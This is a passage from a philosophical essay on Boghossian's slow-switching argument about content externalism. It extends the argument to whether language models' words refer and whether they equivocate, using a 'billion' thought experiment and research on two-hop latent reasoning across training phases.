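Narrow content also helps with people who mistake one thing for two. Kripke's Pierre believes that the city he calls "Londres" is pretty and that the city he calls "London" is not. His beliefs contradict each other in broad content, since both names refer to the same city. But he thinks of the city in two different ways, so his beliefs can differ in narrow content and be consistent.

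Internalists disagree about how much content is narrow. Gabriel Segal thinks all of it is. He points out that people can reason with concepts of substances that don't exist, as chemists did when they believed in phlogiston. Nothing in the chemists' surroundings could have supplied the content of that concept, yet the concept guided their inferences as other concepts do. Segal suspects that concepts of real substances work the same way.

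Brian Loar's view was more moderate. Pitt explains in *Loar's Compromised Internalism* that Loar took thoughts to have both a narrow "psychological" content and a broad "social" content. A moderate internalist could apparently agree that Peter equivocates in broad content but hold that only narrow content matters for his rationality.

### Frege's test for sameness of sense

Frege called a way of thinking about something a "sense" and offered a test for when two senses are the same. As Boghossian states it, senses a and b are the same if and only if there are no circumstances in which a rational person would accept both "a is F" and "b is not F".

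Peter would never accept "Water freezes" while also denying it, even if he was thinking of his childhood lake the first time and his kitchen tap the second, so by Frege's test he has one "water" concept. The man who heard Paderewski play accepts that Paderewski is a great pianist but denies it of the politician, so by the same test he has two "Paderewski" concepts and has not contradicted himself.

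The test could hardly give other results, because Frege defined sameness of sense by what rational people would accept. Boghossian says that Frege designed the theory so that contradicting oneself would always be a sign of irrationality.

But we then need an independent idea of who is rational, because we do not want to conclude that the pundit on *The Daily Show* must have been thinking of two kinds of help. Internalists hoped to use sameness of sense to explain why Peter is rational and the pundit is not, but they cannot apply the test without already knowing which of them is rational.

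The phrase "no circumstances" causes another difficulty. If someone told Peter about the switch, he could rationally accept that the "water" of his childhood contains hydrogen and deny that the "water" in his tap does. An internalist can answer that Peter would then have formed two new concepts. But to check this, we would have to know which of his later thoughts have the same sense as his earlier ones, and we were supposed to use the test to determine that.

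In *Individuating Fregean sense*, Speaks raises a general version of this problem. "Paderewski is Paderewski" can be informative to the confused concertgoer and trivial to someone better informed, so Speaks argues that the test must apply to particular uses of a sentence. But when we ask what other people would accept, they consider their own uses of it, so we need some relation that links their uses to ours.

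Suppose this relation can link uses that differ in sense. Then my use of a sentence might be linked to two other uses, one of which a rational person could accept while doubting the other. By Frege's test, my use would differ in sense from itself, which is absurd. So linked uses must have the same sense, and nobody can apply the test without already having another account of when senses are the same. Frege's test alone therefore cannot establish that Peter has only one "water" concept, though this does not refute internalism.

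### Whether externalists have better answers

Pérez Otero argued in 2010 that every theory of content has to explain Peter's inference about Pavarotti, and that externalists can explain it better. He made the same case in English in *Boghossian's Inference Argument against Content Externalism Reversed* (2014). He considers six things an internalist might say about the name "Pavarotti" and finds fault with all of them.

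| What "Pavarotti" expresses | Is Peter's inference valid? | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| One concept that refers to both men as a single singer | Yes, and its conclusion is true | Two men are not one singer |
| A mixed concept that covers either man, as "jade" covers two minerals | It depends how we read "is" in the second premise | "Pavarotti" seems to name one person |
| A role that different men fill in different places, like "the president" | No | Names do not work like this, and Peter could not find the fallacy |
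| Whoever the thinker first used the name for | Yes, but the second premise is false | Natural languages may have no such words |
| A role, but later uses in an argument copy the first | Yes, but a premise is false | Names are not roles, and Boghossian rejects such copying |
| Two contents that differ because of internal facts Peter can notice | No, but Peter could find this out | It is hard to say what these facts are |

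Pérez Otero thinks the last option is probably the internalist's best. On that option, Peter would be a little irrational, because he could have found the fallacy if he had reflected more. But externalists can use this answer too. Unless they think the meaning of a name is just the person it refers to, they can say that internal facts also contribute to its content.

Externalists can also use Schiffer and Burge's proposal that later uses of a word take their content from earlier ones. David Sosa objects that whatever keeps the content the same might sometimes fail without the thinker noticing. Pérez Otero compares this to a case in which someone says that Aristotle is wise and nobody is wiser than he. It is doubtful that "he" could fail to refer to Aristotle here, and if it could, internalists would have the same problem. This is a fair answer to Sosa, but it does not address Brown's objection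 that the order of Peter's premises would determine which of them were true.

Boghossian's 2014 reply that the puzzle also arises for general terms such as "water" weakens this case considerably. Several of the objections in the table depend on how strange it would be for two singers to share a name in these ways. Pérez Otero admits that a mixed concept does not seem far-fetched for water, and with such a concept Peter's reasoning about the two lakes would be sound.

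Boghossian also suggests that there is a narrow, "syntactic" way to classify Peter's thoughts, with a matching notion of validity under which his inference is valid. A theory of rationality that used this notion could easily explain why Peter is rational. Boghossian admits that the approach has problems but doubts that they are worse than those of Burge's reply or the appeal to logical luck.

One problem is that matching words don't guarantee validity. The argument about the two Rudolphs looks valid on paper, but someone who knows both Rudolphs and confuses them has committed a fallacy. So "syntactic" must refer to symbols in the mind, and internalists need to explain why this person has two "Rudolph" symbols while Peter has only one for "water".

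In *Inferential Rationality and Internalistic Scarecrows*, Faria (2015) objects that no internalist has held the six views in the table. He thinks Pérez Otero attributes to his imaginary internalists a belief that only externalists hold, namely that a change of surroundings can affect whom a name refers to.

Pérez Otero also objects to some of the six views because Boghossian himself calls Peter's inference invalid. Faria answers that Boghossian says this only as a step in a reductio of externalism. Boghossian thinks that externalists have to call the inference invalid, and that this counts against their view. Pérez Otero acknowledges this reading but, Faria complains, keeps returning to the objection.

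Suppose someone secretly moves Faria to Twin Earth, where he later hears a lecture by the twin of the philosopher Ernest Sosa. He remembers that Ernest Sosa attended a conference at Rutgers in 2011, and concludes that the lecturer was there. Faria thinks a sensible internalist would say that "Ernest Sosa" refers to the man on Earth throughout this reasoning. On this view, the reasoning is valid, but Faria has mistaken someone else for Sosa, much as he might mistake a lookalike for Hillary Clinton.

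Faria is right about the reductio, and his internalist gives a simple and natural account of a recent arrival. But the result is the same as in the fourth row of the table, where the first use of a name permanently fixes whom it refers to. Faria says this does not require an unusual kind of word. On Kripke's account, people who learn a name intend to use it for the same person as those they learned it from, and Faria points out that an internalist can treat this intention as something in the head.

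The view that a traveller's words keep their original reference becomes less convincing after a long stay. A traveller who has talked about the local Sosa for forty years intends to use the name both as his old friends did and as his new neighbours do, and he does not know that these intentions conflict. The result is even stranger with "water", because if Peter's word always refers to H2O, he will be wrong for the rest of his life whenever he says there is water in his glass.

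Faria does not adopt the internalist answer. Like Boghossian, he agrees with Pérez Otero that every theory of content faces the problem, and he still prefers to say that Peter is unlucky.

### A word whose associations drift

Narrow content can also change without anyone noticing. On one account, the narrow content of a concept is its "conceptual role", the part it plays in a person's inferences and decisions. That role can shift over the years even if the person stays in the same environment.

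Here is a new example, not one from Boghossian or his critics. Clara grew up in a small flat, and as a child she thought that any detached house with a staircase was a mansion. She came to believe that her piano teacher lived in one. Clara is now an estate agent, and over thirty years she has gradually come to think of only very grand houses as mansions. One day she reasons:

- My piano teacher lived in a mansion.
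- Mansions have at least eight bedrooms.
- So, my piano teacher's house had at least eight bedrooms.

In fact the house had three. Burge can easily handle this case. Clara has always deferred to other English speakers about what "mansion" means, so the word expressed the same concept when she was six as it does now. Her inference is valid, and her belief about the teacher was false from the start.

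An internalist who identifies content with conceptual role has more trouble. As a child, Clara correctly believed that her teacher lived in a detached house with a staircase. If that belief now has the content that "mansion" has in her present reasoning, her inference is valid, but her true belief has become false just because she got used to bigger houses. This is Tye's displacement view, with the same awkward consequence for memory.

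If the belief has kept its old content, Clara is equivocating. Something inside her must still connect the belief to her childhood idea of a mansion, because narrow content depends on her present internal state. If that something is a mental picture of the house, she can recall it and notice her mistake. But it might be a trace that affects her reasoning without coming to mind, and then reflection would help her no more than it helps Peter.

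So a difference in content can be internal without being open to introspection. Bourget and Mendelovici (2021), in *Is Narrow Content's "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?*, defend internalism but treat introspective access as a further claim that internalists need not accept. An internalist who does accept it can say that a hidden trace does not count as content. The content of Clara's old belief must then have changed without her noticing. This change would not violate transparency as Boghossian now defines it, because his definition covers only current thoughts, but it would still make her memory unreliable.

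Conceptual roles also change very easily. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if nearly all of a concept's connections to other concepts count towards its role, nearly any new belief will change its content. Drawing a conclusion usually gives someone a new belief, so on this view even an ordinary inference would slightly change the contents of the words used in it. To avoid this, internalists need to say which connections count, and nobody has found an easy way to do so.

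### Narrow content that can be true or false

Valid inference preserves truth, so if Peter's inference is valid in narrow content, narrow content should be something that can be true or false. On many accounts, it isn't. Ned Block, who developed the idea of conceptual roles, left open whether they are a kind of content at all. Jerry Fodor treated narrow content as a function that assigns a broad content to each environment. Oscar and Twin Oscar share such a function when they think "Lake Superior is full of water". If the lake is full of XYZ, Twin Oscar's thought is true and Oscar's is false, so the function they share is neither true nor false by itself.

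Another suggestion is that the narrow content of "water" is a description, such as "the clear, colourless liquid that fills the lakes around here". Thoughts with descriptive content can be true or false, but "liquid" and "lake" may have broad contents too. We would then have to replace them with further descriptions, and we might run out of suitable words.

*The Components of Content* (Chalmers 1995) offers a more promising account. It uses centred worlds, each of which is a complete way things might be, with one person and one time marked as "me" and "now". The narrow content of a thought is a function from centred worlds to truth values. To find its value for a given world, we ask whether the thought would be true if that world turned out to be the thinker's own. Peter's thought "There is water in this glass" is true for a world with H2O in the lakes and in the glass, and for one with XYZ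 in both. Peter can work this out without investigating his surroundings.

This account handles Pierre's case well. There is a centred world in which "Londres" names a beautiful city far away, perhaps in India, and "London" names a different, ugly city where Pierre lives. Both of his beliefs would be true there, so their narrow contents are consistent.

Appealing to narrow content works less well for Peter. Chalmers holds that a thought's narrow and broad contents always have the same truth value in the thinker's actual world. Suppose externalists are right that Peter's premises, that the old lake contained water and that the new lake contains water, are both true, and that his conclusion that both do is false. The narrow contents of his premises are then also true, and the narrow content of his conclusion is false, so his inference is invalid in narrow content too. The man who never left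 Earth shares Peter's narrow contents, so his inference must also be invalid, although he has only combined a memory with something he can see.

Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne argue in their 2018 book *Narrow Content* that no useful kind of narrow content can determine truth values without strange additions. In one example, two duplicates sit in identical offices and each thinks "I am in room 250". Only one of them is right, so a narrow content must be true or false relative to a person. They argue that it must also be relative to a time. Centred worlds allow for both, but this does not help with Peter's case, because one person can have both of his thoughts about the lakes at almost the same moment.

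Bourget and Mendelovici reply that Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne miss the central claim of internalism, which is only that thoughts represent contents that the thinker's internal state determines. This reply may save internalism in general, but it does not show that Peter reasons validly.

Moderate internalists therefore cannot accept the externalist's account of Peter's broad contents and also use Chalmers's narrow contents to make Peter's inference valid. They could make it valid by saying that "water" refers only to H2O in all Peter's thoughts, which makes his premise about the new lake false, or that it refers to both liquids, which makes his conclusion true. But either way, they would have to deny that the word has come to refer to different liquids in different thoughts.

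Internalists could instead define validity without reference to truth, calling an inference valid if it follows the right pattern of mental symbols. They would then have to explain why following such patterns matters. The obvious explanation is that people who follow them usually reach true conclusions in a normal environment, but Struble, who accepts externalism, can say much the same.

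## Whether the argument applies to a trained language model

Boghossian's argument applies to a language model only if something outside the model helps determine what its words mean. When a model writes "water", for example, the word would have to stand for H2O because of facts outside the model. But a model has never seen or touched water, so it is not obvious that its words stand for anything.

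Philosophers disagree about whether a model's words have content and where that content comes from, and Peter's problem can arise for a model on only some of their views. Two communities of writers might give one word two contents if a model's words take their content from its training text, but the model cannot equivocate if its words have no content. None of the philosophers below considers a model that goes through something like slow switching, so comparing a model to Peter extends their theories beyond what they wrote.

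### Content from the history of a word

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) describe two ways the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" might appear. In one, ants crawling through sand happen to leave a trail in that shape. In the other, a logic student named Luke texts it to someone. Luke has read only one line about Peano, and that line was wrong, because Gödel proved the theorem.

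Luke has said something false about Peano, while the ants have not said anything. Luke managed to refer to Peano because he got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. His own knowledge does not explain it, since he could not tell Peano from Gödel.

A model trained on the same line gets the name from the same people. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore reject the argument that models cannot refer because they receive only strings of symbols. The strings have a history, and a speaker can benefit from that history without knowing it. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model belongs to the community of speakers as Luke does. A model might need an intention to use words as others do, though perhaps only the undemanding kind a small child has.

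On Kripke's theory of names, parents name a baby, other people pick up the name from them, and it passes from speaker to speaker in a chain. Kripke required each new speaker to intend to use the name for the same person as before. Someone who hears about Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark has left the chain. Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, thinks that models don't need this intention.

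Koch assumes that models have no intentions, but argues that training serves the same purpose. Developers build a model to keep using words as the writers of its training text used them, so it cannot decide to call an aardvark "Napoleon". Koch extends the argument to words like "water" and "gold", because Kripke thought that speakers pass these on in much the same way as names.

In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green (2025) doubts that models use words exactly as people do, because models learn and process words so differently. He prefers an argument based on J. L. Austin's idea of a "phatic act", roughly the act of uttering words as part of a language with a grammar. If Green utters a Swahili sentence he doesn't understand, its words still have their usual meaning. He thinks the same is true of models' words, because models are sensitive to grammar.

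In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch replies that he was comparing what models and people do with words, not the mechanisms that produce this behavior. He also argues that grammar is not enough for reference. If he invented the name "Buguhajorishka" and somebody happened to have it, his sentences using the name would not be about that person, even if they were grammatical.

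Koch's objection is convincing, and it matters for Peter's problem. Two communities can use a word for different things while following the same grammar, so something other than grammar, such as the word's history, must explain why the contents differ.

Green describes a case that resembles Peter's. Suppose a model's training text often mentions both Aristotle the philosopher and Aristotle Onassis, the shipping magnate. Green thinks "Aristotle" will be ambiguous in the model's output. The surrounding words will often show which man it stands for, but sometimes there may be no fact of the matter. He adds that competent human speakers sometimes speak ambiguously without being aware of it, which is what Boghossian says about Peter.

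Koch claims only that a model's words refer, not that the model refers to things or has thoughts about them. Words that refer are enough for equivocation, because a printed argument about the two Rudolphs can contain an equivocation even though paper has no thoughts. So the parts of Boghossian's argument about hidden fallacies could apply to a model. But Boghossian also claims that Peter is fully rational and that a rational thinker can avoid simple fallacies by reflection. To apply those claims to a model, we would have to show that it is a thinker whose rationality we can assess, and Koch's theory gives us no reason to believe that.

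### Content from what training selects

In the first version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière start from a puzzle by Stevan Harnad. Someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary could look up word after word without ever finding out what any of them stood for. A language model seems to be in a similar position, except that it works with vectors, which are lists of numbers, instead of written symbols.

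They distinguish five things that researchers call "grounding", such as links from words to sensory images or to other words. Only one, referential grounding, connects a representation to the thing it represents. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that this is the kind that matters, but thinks nobody has yet explained how models could have it.

The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for referential grounding. First, an internal state must carry information about something in the world. Second, the state must have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information.

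In a summary of the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière explain how a model could meet both conditions. People who write about uranium have usually learned about it from instruments, experiments or other people, so their text carries information about uranium. A model trained on that text can acquire some of this information. Developers then fine-tune the model to give accurate answers. If an internal state survives this training because it helps the model answer correctly, and it helps because it carries information about uranium, then it has the function of carrying that information.

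They also suggest, more cautiously, that learning to predict text may sometimes be enough. A model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game may develop internal states that track the positions of the pieces, because these states help it predict the next move.

A second content is harder to acquire on this theory than on Koch's. Training on a new community's text has to pass on a word with a different history and also select some internal state because that state carries information about the new thing. If the state that served for the old thing works equally well for the new one, training may not create another. Coelho Mollo and Millière also warn that a model's contents may be "alien", in that they may not match human concepts. A state that responds to the word "water" on two planets might not stand for either liquid.

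### If the outputs mean nothing

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have meaning only if whoever produces them has the right intentions. Suppose that Sita mistakes a cricket bat stuck in a window for an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, and if they took "bat" in that sense, they would interpret her statement as true. Intuitively, she has still said something false because she meant the animal, so her intention determines what she said.

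Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a similar point about the word "boot", which means footwear in Canada but can also mean the luggage space of a car in Britain. If Sita says there is something in the boot, her intention determines which variety of English she is speaking. They think a model cannot have such intentions, because it processes numbers that stand for tokens and has no way of knowing that the tokens belong to a language. A similar program could train on protein sequences instead.

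Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether it means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. This is true only at the start of processing. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) explain that a model begins with a generic vector for each token and then refines it, layer by layer, in light of the surrounding tokens. The vector for "bat" in a sentence about caves can therefore differ from the vector for "bat" in a sentence about cricket. They could reply that a difference between vectors is not an intention to talk about animals. That is fair, but Koch would deny that the model needs such an intention.

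If they are right, a model cannot commit Peter's fallacy, but its readers still can. They say that readers supply an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text, and do well to choose the meaning likely to teach them most. A reader who did this separately for each line of an argument might take a word in one sense in the first line and another in the next, and so accept a conclusion that does not follow.

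### Twin models

Externalists can use one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples as a version of Twin Earth for language models. In the example, a community's language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings, and its writers happen to produce text with all the same statistical patterns as English text. A model trained on their text would plausibly have exactly the same weights as a model trained on ours. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use this to argue that a model's output does not respond to what its training text means.

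An externalist can agree that the two models would have the same weights and still say that their words have different contents, because those words have different histories. Unlike Oscar and Twin Oscar, the two models could be exact duplicates, since two computers can store the same numbers.

Twin models would share whatever narrow content they had. On one internalist view, a word's content is its role in reasoning, and a model could learn such roles from text alone. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a pattern of use is not enough to give even a simple word like "and" its content. An electronic switch that turns on only when both its inputs are on follows the same pattern, but it does not express the concept "and".

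Chalmers's account of narrow content would have the same difficulty with a switched model as it has with Peter. It is also unclear what to mark as "me" in a centred world when a model is answering thousands of people at once.

### From Peter to a model

If a model's words do take their content from the history of its training text, we can compare its training with Peter's life:

| Peter | The model |
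|---|---|
| Years on Earth | A training phase on one community's text |
| Years on Twin Earth | A later phase on another community's text |
| Neighbours who use "water" for one liquid or the other | Writers who use a word in one sense or the other |
| One word, "water" | One token, or one fixed sequence of tokens |
| His memory of the lake | Weights that the earlier text helped to set |
| A train of thought | A chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer |

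"Billion" is a real example of a word that two communities have used differently. In older British usage it meant a million million (10¹²), while in American usage it meant a thousand million (10⁹). In December 1974 the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, told Parliament that ministers would use the word in the American sense. British writers did not all change at the same time, so no single date separates the two senses in British text.

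Suppose that a model learns about a fund from an older British text, and later learns about a debt from a newer one. Both texts are accurate, and the amounts have not changed since. The model then writes:

- The fund holds 3 billion pounds.
- The debt is 5 billion pounds.
- So, the fund is smaller than the debt.

The fund holds 3 × 10¹² pounds and the debt is 5 × 10⁹ pounds, so the fund is 600 times the size of the debt. If "billion" keeps the sense it had in each source, both premises are true and the conclusion is false, because the argument compares amounts in different units as if they were in the same unit.

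The "billion" example applies better to a language model than the "water" example does. Peter acquires the concept twater partly by drinking and washing in XYZ, which a model cannot do. "Billion", like "arthritis" in Burge's example, gets its meaning from how a community uses it rather than from the hidden nature of a substance, and a model can be in contact with that usage through text.

### A version that the model could not catch

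A real model could probably avoid this mistake. Encyclopedias and style guides explain the two senses of "billion", so a model could learn both in training and mention them in its chain of thought. It could also infer that three million million pounds was many times Britain's annual economic output when people still used the older sense. If it had all this information and still gave the wrong answer, it would be like someone who knows both Rudolphs and mixes them up through inattention.

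To put the model in Peter's position, we have to remove this evidence. Imagine a developer who trains a model on two collections of text in turn. Every writer in the first uses "billion" for a million million, and every writer in the second uses it for a thousand million. Before training begins, the developer deletes:

- every passage that defines "billion" or mentions that it has two senses;
- every passage that writes out a billion in figures or compares it with a million;
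- every passage that would allow a reader to estimate the size of a billion, such as one that gives the population of the world.

The developer also makes the dates, spelling and style uniform across the two collections, so the model cannot use them to distinguish older text from newer. The fund still appears only in the first collection and the debt only in the second, but "billion" follows the same patterns in both.

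The model can learn from this text that 3 billion is less than 5 billion and that 4 billion is twice 2 billion, but not how large a billion is. Someone could read both collections in full and never find out that the writers meant different numbers. To find out, they would have to ask the writers or count the money, just as Peter would have to analyse the liquid in his glass.

Koch's theory still allows "billion" to have two contents here, because the word reached the model through two communities. Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory makes this less likely. A single internal state that helped the model order amounts would work equally well in both training phases, so nothing in training would favor separate states for 10¹² and 10⁹. That state's function might be only to track how many of a writer's own large units there are. If so, "billion" would work rather like "here" in Sorensen's example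 of the sleeping train passenger. It would have one general meaning but pick out a different number for each group of writers, and the argument about the fund would still be fallacious.

An internalist who identifies a word's content with its role in reasoning would disagree. On this view, "billion" has a single content because it plays the same role throughout the model's reasoning, so the inference is valid. But the internalist still has to say which number, if any, the word stands for, and its role does not determine that.

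### What each account implies for the model

Displacement, cohabitation and Schiffer and Burge's view, which we can call linked reference because later uses of a word take their content from the first, each give a different diagnosis of the model's mistake:

| Account | "The fund holds 3 billion pounds" | "The debt is 5 billion pounds" | Is the inference valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement by the newer sense | False | True | Yes |
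| Linked reference, starting with the fund | True | False | Yes |
| Linked reference, starting with the debt | False | True | Yes |
| Cohabitation without a link | True | True | No |

The conclusion is false in every row, and the model writes the same words each time, so we cannot tell from its answer alone which account is correct.

Displacement is more complicated for a model. Tye thought that Peter's present surroundings would determine what he meant, but a model's last training phase is often much smaller than its first. Koch discusses Gareth Evans's theory that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information a speaker associates with it. Koch suggests that the closest thing to this information in a model would be its stored statistics about the words that appear around the name. If most of the text that shaped these statistics used the older sense of "billion", the older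 sense might displace the newer one. The model's statement about the fund would then be true and its statement about the debt false.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that a model may also have no dominant source for a name. Millions of people are called Muhammad, and the model may have been trained on text about many of them. If the dominant source is a famous boxer, the model would be referring to him even when it told another Muhammad his credit score. This is a good objection to applying Evans's theory to the whole name. A defender could look instead for the source of the particular facts the model is using, but that would bring back cohabitation, because the facts about the fund and the debt have different sources.

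How models work gives some support to linked reference. Millière and Buckner describe attention, a mechanism that lets a model combine information from different tokens in a text. For example, attention can connect the word "it" with "the class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy." Likewise, when a model writes "billion" for the second time, attention can draw on the first use. But the model also draws on what it learned about the debt from writers who used the newer sense. Attention makes both kinds of information available, but it doesn't settle which one determines the content.

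A model can also answer without writing out any steps. If we ask whether the fund or the debt is larger, it may reply "the debt". That reply does not contain the word "billion", so there is no first use of the word that a second use could take its content from.

The case for cohabitation is much the same as it was for Peter's memory of the lake. A text about 3 × 10¹² pounds caused the model to store its information about the fund. If that information came to be about 3 × 10⁹ pounds, it would go from accurate to false just because the model was later trained on a text about a debt. Cohabitation is therefore the most natural account for anyone who accepts Koch's theory, provided that the stored information survives later training, which experiments would have to establish.

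### Where the comparison breaks down

Peter spends years on one planet and then years on the other, but developers do not usually arrange pretraining text by date. The same stretch of training may include an old British newspaper, a recent American one and an article about both senses of "billion", so the text may alternate often between the two senses. For a clean switch, a developer would have to train the model first on text with one sense and then on text with the other.

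On Struble's view, this mixing makes hidden equivocation less likely. If both senses of "billion" were present from the start of training, perhaps the model's word covers both numbers, as "jade" covers two minerals. But then the meaning of "3 billion pounds" is unclear, because a fund can't hold two amounts at once.

Alternatively, the word might not refer definitely to either number. Mandelkern and Linzen agree with a reviewer's suggestion that models may belong to many speech communities, which could make much of their reference indeterminate. They add that the same is true of people to a lesser extent. We could then apply Field's approach to indeterminate words and try each sense in turn. The argument about the fund is valid in each sense, but its premises are never both true. The model would not be equivocating, though it would still reach a false conclusion.

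Prompts also give a model clues that Peter lacks. The two planets look alike to him, but a question that mentions 1950, or a British ministry, can change how a model processes "billion". Rhee (2026) argues in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* that a word has many "referential profiles", and that context determines which one a model uses. For example, a model can distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Rhee accepts that a word's history can connect it with the world, but says that this does not explain how a model selects the right profile. In the strict version of the "billion" example, the developer has removed the contextual clues.

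The person who writes the prompt may also affect what the model's words mean. Koch allows that a model could take over a name's reference from a user who introduces it in a chat. If the user means a thousand million by "billion", the model's reply might use the word in that sense throughout, even when it repeats a fact from an older text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give a reason to expect this of human speakers. They say Sita cannot use "boot" for part of a car when talking to Canadians, because she has no reason to think they will understand. If a similar rule applied to models, the argument about the fund would be valid but its first premise would be false, whatever had happened in training.

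A training phase also ends, whereas Peter keeps meeting new samples of XYZ. After training, developers usually leave a model's weights fixed while people use it, and Koch notes that most current models do not add users' prompts to their training data. Such a model could talk for years with people who used a word differently without going through anything like Peter's slow switch, unless its developer trained it again.

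Finally, Peter remembers particular occasions. If someone told him about the move, he could work out that the lake from his childhood contained H2O and that last night's bath contained XYZ. A model may have learned that the fund holds 3 billion pounds without keeping any record of where it learned this. If someone then told it that "billion" had two senses, it could correct its mistake only if it could still tell which community the fact had come from.

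## Whether models combine and confuse facts learned in different phases

AI researchers have studied inferences with the same structure as Peter's. To work out where the singer he heard yesterday once swam, Peter goes from the singer to Pavarotti and then from Pavarotti to Lake Taupo. Researchers call a question that takes two such steps a two-hop question, and the item in the middle, here Pavarotti, the bridge entity. Peter's fallacy occurs at the bridge entity because two men share the name "Pavarotti".

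A model could make this mistake across training phases only if it retained the fact from the earlier phase, combined it with a fact from the later one, and treated the two men as one. Researchers have tested each condition, but apparently never all three together.

### Joining facts without writing them down

A model that uses a chain of thought can write out both facts and then infer the answer from them. Without a chain of thought, it has to combine the facts internally before it produces the first word of its answer. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) tests whether models can combine facts internally.

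The researchers invented 693 triplets of a person, their spouse and the spouse's birth city. In one triplet, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. Since the facts were invented, no model could have learned the answers in pretraining. The researchers then fine-tuned four models (Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o) on questions and answers about these people, with 30 wordings of each.

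For 450 of the triplets, the training data included both the two separate facts and a two-hop question, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", to teach the models to combine facts. For the other 243 triplets, the models saw only the separate facts, in different documents, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test.

All four models learned the separate facts and did well on the test questions when they could reason in writing. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers could also measure the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer. It was about the same as the probability assigned to an answer taken at random from another test question.

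Balesni and colleagues tried two ways of helping the models combine the facts, and neither worked. A model works layer by layer, so it has to look up Russ's spouse in a lower layer than Hay's birthplace. They therefore trained facts about spouses into lower layers and facts about birthplaces into higher ones. They also added training that pushed the model to represent Hay internally while it processed the question.

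Llama did give some correct immediate answers when both facts had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt. Facts from different training phases usually do not appear in the same document.

### One fact from pretraining and one from fine-tuning

Another of their experiments is closer to Peter's situation. The researchers made 17 small datasets, each with about 20 invented facts that connected a fictional person to something real. One fact was that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on these facts and relied on pretraining for facts about the real things, such as who created Scala. Then they asked the model two-hop questions, such as when her favourite language was released, without letting it write out intermediate steps.

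The model got about 20% of these questions right, clearly above chance. It recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time, so it combined at most about a third of the pairs in which it could recall both facts. Balesni and colleagues do not know why it could combine an invented fact with a real one but not with another invented one.

This is a modest success by one small model, but it shows that a fact from pretraining and a fact from fine-tuning can combine inside a model with no written premise to inspect. They also combined in the same order as in Peter's case. Peter knows from his later life that the singer is Pavarotti, and from his earlier life what Pavarotti did.

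If a model wrote out Peter's argument, a reader could ask which Pavarotti each premise was about. A reader who saw only the answer "Lake Taupo" might still discover that it was false, but couldn't tell from it that the model had confused two men.

### Why models often fail to join facts

Newer and much larger models still often fail at this. In *ImplicitHop* (2026), DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models without written reasoning correctly answered only 37–64% of two-hop questions about real facts from memory, although they had learned every fact involved. When the prompt contained the facts, under invented names, they correctly answered at least 94% of questions with up to three hops. Even the scores from memory may overstate how often the models combined facts, because the answer to a real-world question may have appeared in a single training document.

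The ability also develops late in pretraining. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested a series of models on birth years that they could find only by way of another person. Most did little better than guessing. The largest models, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training, reached about 50%, but they lost most of their advantage when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

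Balesni and colleagues suspect that models have trouble combining the two facts because of the bridge entity, the name that the facts share. A model has to produce "Hay" when it learns that Russ is married to Hay, but it receives "Hay" as input when it learns that Hay was born in Showing. The internal state that produces the name may not work for looking up the birthplace.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found evidence for something similar in small models trained on invented symbols. The models could reliably use a fact as the second step of a new two-hop question only if they had practised using it that way in training, and they failed if they had learned it only on its own. The lower layers still represented the bridge correctly, but the upper layers had mostly learned to turn such representations into output.

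To see what happens when joining succeeds, the researchers also took the model's internal state for an entity in one context and substituted it for the state for the same entity in another. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong. Later it usually didn't, and the models got better at joining facts at about the same time. So joining seems to depend on representing the bridge consistently across contexts.

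Changing a model's design can help it combine facts, but the improvement doesn't always last. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, built small models that pass the bridge entity back to the start of the network as if it were a new input word. Two of their three versions answered almost all the hard two-hop questions when trained to predict only the answers. When they trained such models to predict every token, as developers do with language models, accuracy rose and then declined.

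A model that fails to join two facts cannot equivocate between them, but it will also miss many valid inferences. If developers make models better at joining facts, they may also make hidden equivocation more common. Representing a name the same way in every context is useful when the name refers to one person, but it would connect facts about different people if the name referred to two. Zhang and colleagues did not test names shared by two people, so this is only a reasonable guess.

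### Whether the earlier fact survives

Cohabitation requires the earlier fact to survive the later phase. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on twenty invented facts, one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. Some test questions required the model to combine a new fact with older knowledge. For example, would a Zorvathine vessel stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen?

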